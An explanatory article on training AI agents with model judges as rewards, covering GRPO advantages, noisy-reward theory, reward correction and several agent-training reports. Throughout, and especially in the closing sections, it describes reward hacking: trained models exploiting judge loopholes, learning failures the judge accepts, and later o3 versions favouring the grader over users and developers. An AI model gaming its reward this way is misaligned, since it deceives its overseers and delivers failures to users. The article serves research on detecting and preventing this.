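The mistake gets 4.6 times as much advantage on the hard task as on the easier one, and it is the only behaviour that training reinforces on the hard task. On the easier task, five-sixths of the positive advantage goes to good attempts. If the judge had rejected all eight attempts at the hard task, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from them, which is much better than learning to repeat the mistake.

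The large advantage for a lone success helps the model learn from rare successes, provided the success is real. But more attempts fail on hard tasks, so the judge has more chances to accept a failure by mistake. With a false-positive rate of 15% and independent errors, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight failed attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. Yang and colleagues sensibly discard groups in which all rewards are equal, but a single wrong acceptance keeps a group of failures in the training data.

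### Rating each attempt or comparing the group

GRPO only uses differences within a group, so some judging errors cancel out. If a judge rates every attempt one point too high, the advantages don't change, although the same leniency would distort the results of a fixed threshold.

Ties are a bigger problem, since a group in which every attempt gets a 4 provides no information. GRPO also magnifies small differences. Seven ratings of 3 and one of 4 give the same advantages as seven rejections and one acceptance, even if the 4 came from random variation in the judge's ratings.

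OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training agents, has the judge compare attempts at the same task. It puts all the attempts into one prompt, removes the opening text they share and has the judge score each attempt between 0 and 1. GRPO uses these scores as rewards. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight attempts, because a very large group can confuse the judge.

One argument for RULER is that models can compare attempts more easily than they can score them in isolation. Another, that GRPO needs only the ranking, isn't quite right, because the advantages also depend on the distances between scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of +1, 0 and −1, while scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which have the same order, give +0.69, +0.46 and −1.15.

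According to OpenPipe, models trained with RULER did slightly better than models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of four tasks. These are the vendor's own results, so they need independent confirmation. They also don't show whether comparing attempts works better than rating them separately. Testing that would require using the same judge for both.

Comparing attempts is also risky when all of them fail. If all eight attempts buy alkaline batteries, the judge may give one 0.3 for a tidy checkout and the rest 0.2. GRPO then gives that one an advantage of +2.47, the same as if it had been the only success. OpenPipe's software lets developers add other rewards to the judge's scores, so they could include an absolute measure of success from a program that checks the order.

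### What the theory of noisy rewards predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, analyse how errors in the reward affect GRPO. If a judge has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, good attempts earn an average reward of *r* and bad ones an average of *f*. The useful signal is the difference, known as Youden's index:

*J* = *r* − *f*

The average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by *J* / *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the share of bad attempts and *η* the learning rate, then *p* changes at this speed:

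d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J* / *σ*) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

The sign of *J* determines the direction of learning:

- If *J* is positive, bad attempts become rarer and eventually disappear. Errors in the reward slow this down but don't change the final result.
- If *J* is zero, the reward contains no information about quality, and the model drifts without improving.
- If *J* is negative, the judge prefers bad attempts, and training makes them more common until they take over.

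Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

On AgentRewardBench, *J* was about 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge and 0.55 for the NNetNav judge. According to the theory, either judge could train an agent until it made no mistakes. This seems far too optimistic, because the theory assumes that the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often. In the shopping example, *J* starts at 0.54 but is negative after two rounds, because the failures that remain are the ones the judge accepts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can change during training and that their equation only gives the direction of learning at each moment.

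El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how much of the learning signal from a perfect judge survives:

share of the signal left = *J* × (standard deviation of the true rewards) / (standard deviation of the judge's rewards)

For the invented judge from the section on thresholds, this gives the following shares:

| Agent's success rate | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 5 |
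|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 24% |
| 30% | 46% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 37% |

An imperfect judge thus loses most of the signal on the hardest tasks. The table also shows that the best threshold can depend on how the scores are used. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the earlier calculation favoured accepting only attempts scored 5 if a bad example hurt as much as a good one helped. For GRPO, a threshold of 4 preserves more of the signal, because the model also learns from rejected attempts and a threshold of 5 rejects more than half of the good attempts.

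El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors worsen the final result even when *J* is positive, which seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a penalty for moving too far from the original model during training, while the basic model by Rad and colleagues has no such penalty. When errors weaken the reward, the penalty has relatively more influence and keeps the trained model closer to where it started.

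### Correcting the reward

The formula that corrects a reported success rate can also correct each reward, if the developer knows the judge's error rates:

corrected reward = (judge's reward − *f*) / *J*

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%, *J* is 0.5, so an accepted attempt gets 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for a good attempt and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for a bad one, which are the true values.

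This has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the judge's rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

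The correction can't identify which acceptances were wrong. It multiplies all advantages in a group by the same number, so a wrongly accepted attempt still gets a positive advantage, and usually a larger one than before. In Dr. GRPO, if the error rates are the same for all tasks, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 / *J*. This is equivalent to making the updates larger and weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

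El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and code problems with small models. In their best result with a real reward model, Dr. GRPO's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On code, where the reward model accepted 53% of bad solutions, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

For ordinary GRPO, they also tried the corrected rewards without the new standard deviation. In theory this should change nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.65 points in one comparison, probably because of random variation between training runs. The full correction's gain in the same comparison was smaller, at 2.65 points, so it could be random too.

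Estimating the error rates takes a lot of labels. By the paper's formula, about 880 good and 880 bad examples are enough to estimate *J* to within 20% with 95% confidence when *J* is 0.5, and about 3,500 of each are enough when *J* is 0.25. A small *J* also makes the corrected rewards extreme. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 75%, they would be +5 and −15.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applies the correction to an agent that operates desktop computers. Sumyk and Kosovan used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, saw only the request and the final screenshot. They estimated the judge's error rates separately for each operating system, using tasks they had kept out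 of training.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdicts as rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

These results are for agents trained separately on each system. When one agent learned all three, the correction added only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

The uncorrected verdicts helped on every benchmark, even though the judge saw so little. The extra gain from the correction is harder to explain, because within one operating system the correction gives all accepted attempts one value and all rejected attempts another, which adds no information about which attempts were good. The benefit may come from the size of the rewards or from giving rejected attempts a negative reward. A control run with similar but arbitrary values would help settle this.

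Sumyk and Kosovan also assume that the judge's error rates are fixed, but these rates will change if the agent learns to produce failures that the judge accepts more often.

### Random errors and real judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report results that seem reassuring about errors in the reward. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write short Python programs, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They deliberately corrupted some rewards during training, then scored the trained model with correct test results. With error rates of up to 20%, the average score was within one point of the 89.0 reached without errors. With 30% errors, it was two points lower.

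The individual results are uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. More importantly, the errors were unusually mild, because the program either reversed every reward in a group or left them all unchanged. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, but correct groups outnumber reversed ones, so at a 10% error rate 80% of the signal remains on average.

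Plesner and colleagues also tried errors that affected only part of a group, and they tried two language models as judges. The judges read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test.

| Source of the rewards | Final score |
|---|---|
| Correct test results | 88.4 |
| 10% errors, reversing a whole group | 88.3 |
| 10% errors, reversing one test for a whole group | 88.1 |
| 10% errors, reversing all tests for one attempt | 86.3 |
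| 10% errors, reversing one test for one attempt | 85.2 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 86.9 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 65.2 |

A trajectory judge that rates attempts separately can misjudge one and get the others right, so errors in single attempts are the better comparison for it. Such errors lower the score by two to three points. With the smaller judge, the model reached a score of 70.4 early in training and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, but the gap between them is large.

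Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, though the smaller one had lower precision. High recall therefore doesn't guarantee successful training. Plesner and colleagues also say that the random errors they tested don't represent a judge's persistent blind spots, so the experiments with those errors show only that a model can learn despite random mistakes.

### Training agents with a judge

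OpenWebRL shows that training with a judge's scores as rewards can work on real websites. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 412 successful trajectories from a larger model, then trained it with GRPO on about 2,200 tasks. The judge, GPT-4.1, received the request, the actions, the browser's feedback, recent screenshots and the final reply. An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed the judge's evaluation and followed the required format.

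The average success rate on three benchmarks was 39.3% for the original model, 52.0% after fine-tuning and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. A typical run needed 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each.

To avoid this expense, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 trajectories with verdicts from GPT-4.1. At the same price per call, those verdicts would cost about $160. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new trajectories. The agent trained with it had an average success rate of 68.3%, but results varied more on individual benchmarks, with the agent doing 5.2 points worse on WebVoyager and 4.7 points better on DeepShop.

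This judge was trained from a model the same size as the one the agent exploited, so specialized training can evidently make a big difference. But the 89.8% measures agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with people, so it can't be used to detect mistakes the smaller judge learned from GPT-4.1.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that the manufacturer vivo trained on hundreds of real phones. The first judge gave one overall verdict and could pass a trajectory that met any one of several conditions. The new judge requires every condition on a list to hold, with each condition linked to a particular screen, and judges every trajectory five times. With the new judge, the trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

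Ye and colleagues made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The itemized checks are the more likely cause of the gain, since a majority vote barely reduced wrong acceptances in the tests by Andrade and colleagues. The benchmark has 150 tasks, so the gain amounts to about seven tasks. Model judges also score the benchmark, and people decide the cases on which the judges disagree.

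The agent's reward combines progress with efficiency:

reward = 0.5 × (subgoals reached / subgoals needed) + 0.5 × (subgoals needed / steps taken)

As printed, the formula can reward giving up more than finishing the task. If a task needs five subgoals, an agent that reaches all of them in six steps gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.92. An agent that gives up after one step gets 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, even if it achieved nothing. The actual system presumably limits the second term or counts only useful steps, because otherwise the agent would learn to quit immediately. A reward formula is worth testing on a few extreme trajectories, such as quitting after one step, before training starts.

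Ye and colleagues train on tasks of medium difficulty and discard groups with very high or very low success rates because such groups show too little contrast. Doing so should also limit the damage from wrong acceptances on very hard tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a wider trend towards combining several kinds of reward, such as program checks and model judges.

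### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge can have many flaws that never matter because the model never produces the behaviour that would exploit them. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, showed how to predict which one a model will exploit first. They multiply two numbers that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = (how often the model produces a bad pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

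Suppose a training step includes 256 attempts. If a bad pattern appears in 4% of attempts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the judge wrongly rewards it about six times per step. If another bad pattern appears in only 0.3% of attempts and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the judge wrongly rewards it less than once per step on average. Training is therefore more likely to reinforce the first pattern, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

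Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in 36 GRPO runs, using seven judges that compared its answers with reference answers. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The first pattern it exploited was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2.

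All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model originally solved about 17% of the time, and none on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time. A wrongly accepted answer got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones, for the same reason as in the GRPO example.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether the model being trained would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but was exploited in only one of three runs.

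Fixing a single flaw didn't help much either. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the model had exploited before, but the model exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples, because the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. In six further runs with only 3% to 3.8% planted examples, exposure again predicted the first exploited pattern every time. The method also covers only known patterns and predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over afterwards, much as the disguised failures do in the shopping example.

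Nobody has tested this on agent trajectories, but the calculation is easy to adapt. A developer can collect trajectories from the agent before training, have people find the failures among those the judge accepted, and sort these failures by type of mistake. The exposure for each type is the number of accepted failures of that type divided by the number of trajectories collected. If 20 of 500 trajectories are accepted purchases of the wrong product, the exposure is 4%. The developer should count hard tasks separately. A rare type of mistake may not appear in the sample, so the developer should also repeat the check during training.

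### Learning to favour the grader

The exposure calculation assumes that a model finds flaws by chance. A model that has learned to act on its beliefs about the grader might find flaws that its earlier behaviour gave no sign of.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models put their grader's wishes above those of users or developers. This is hard to measure because a model that does what its grader likes may think that the user wants the same thing. They therefore fine-tuned models on made-up documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, and then observed whose wishes the models followed.

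In this test, later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The versions came from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training.

If agents trained with a trajectory judge change in the same way, replacing a flawed judge late in training may not solve the problem. The agent could keep a general tendency to do what it predicts its judge will score highly, and the new judge will have flaws too.
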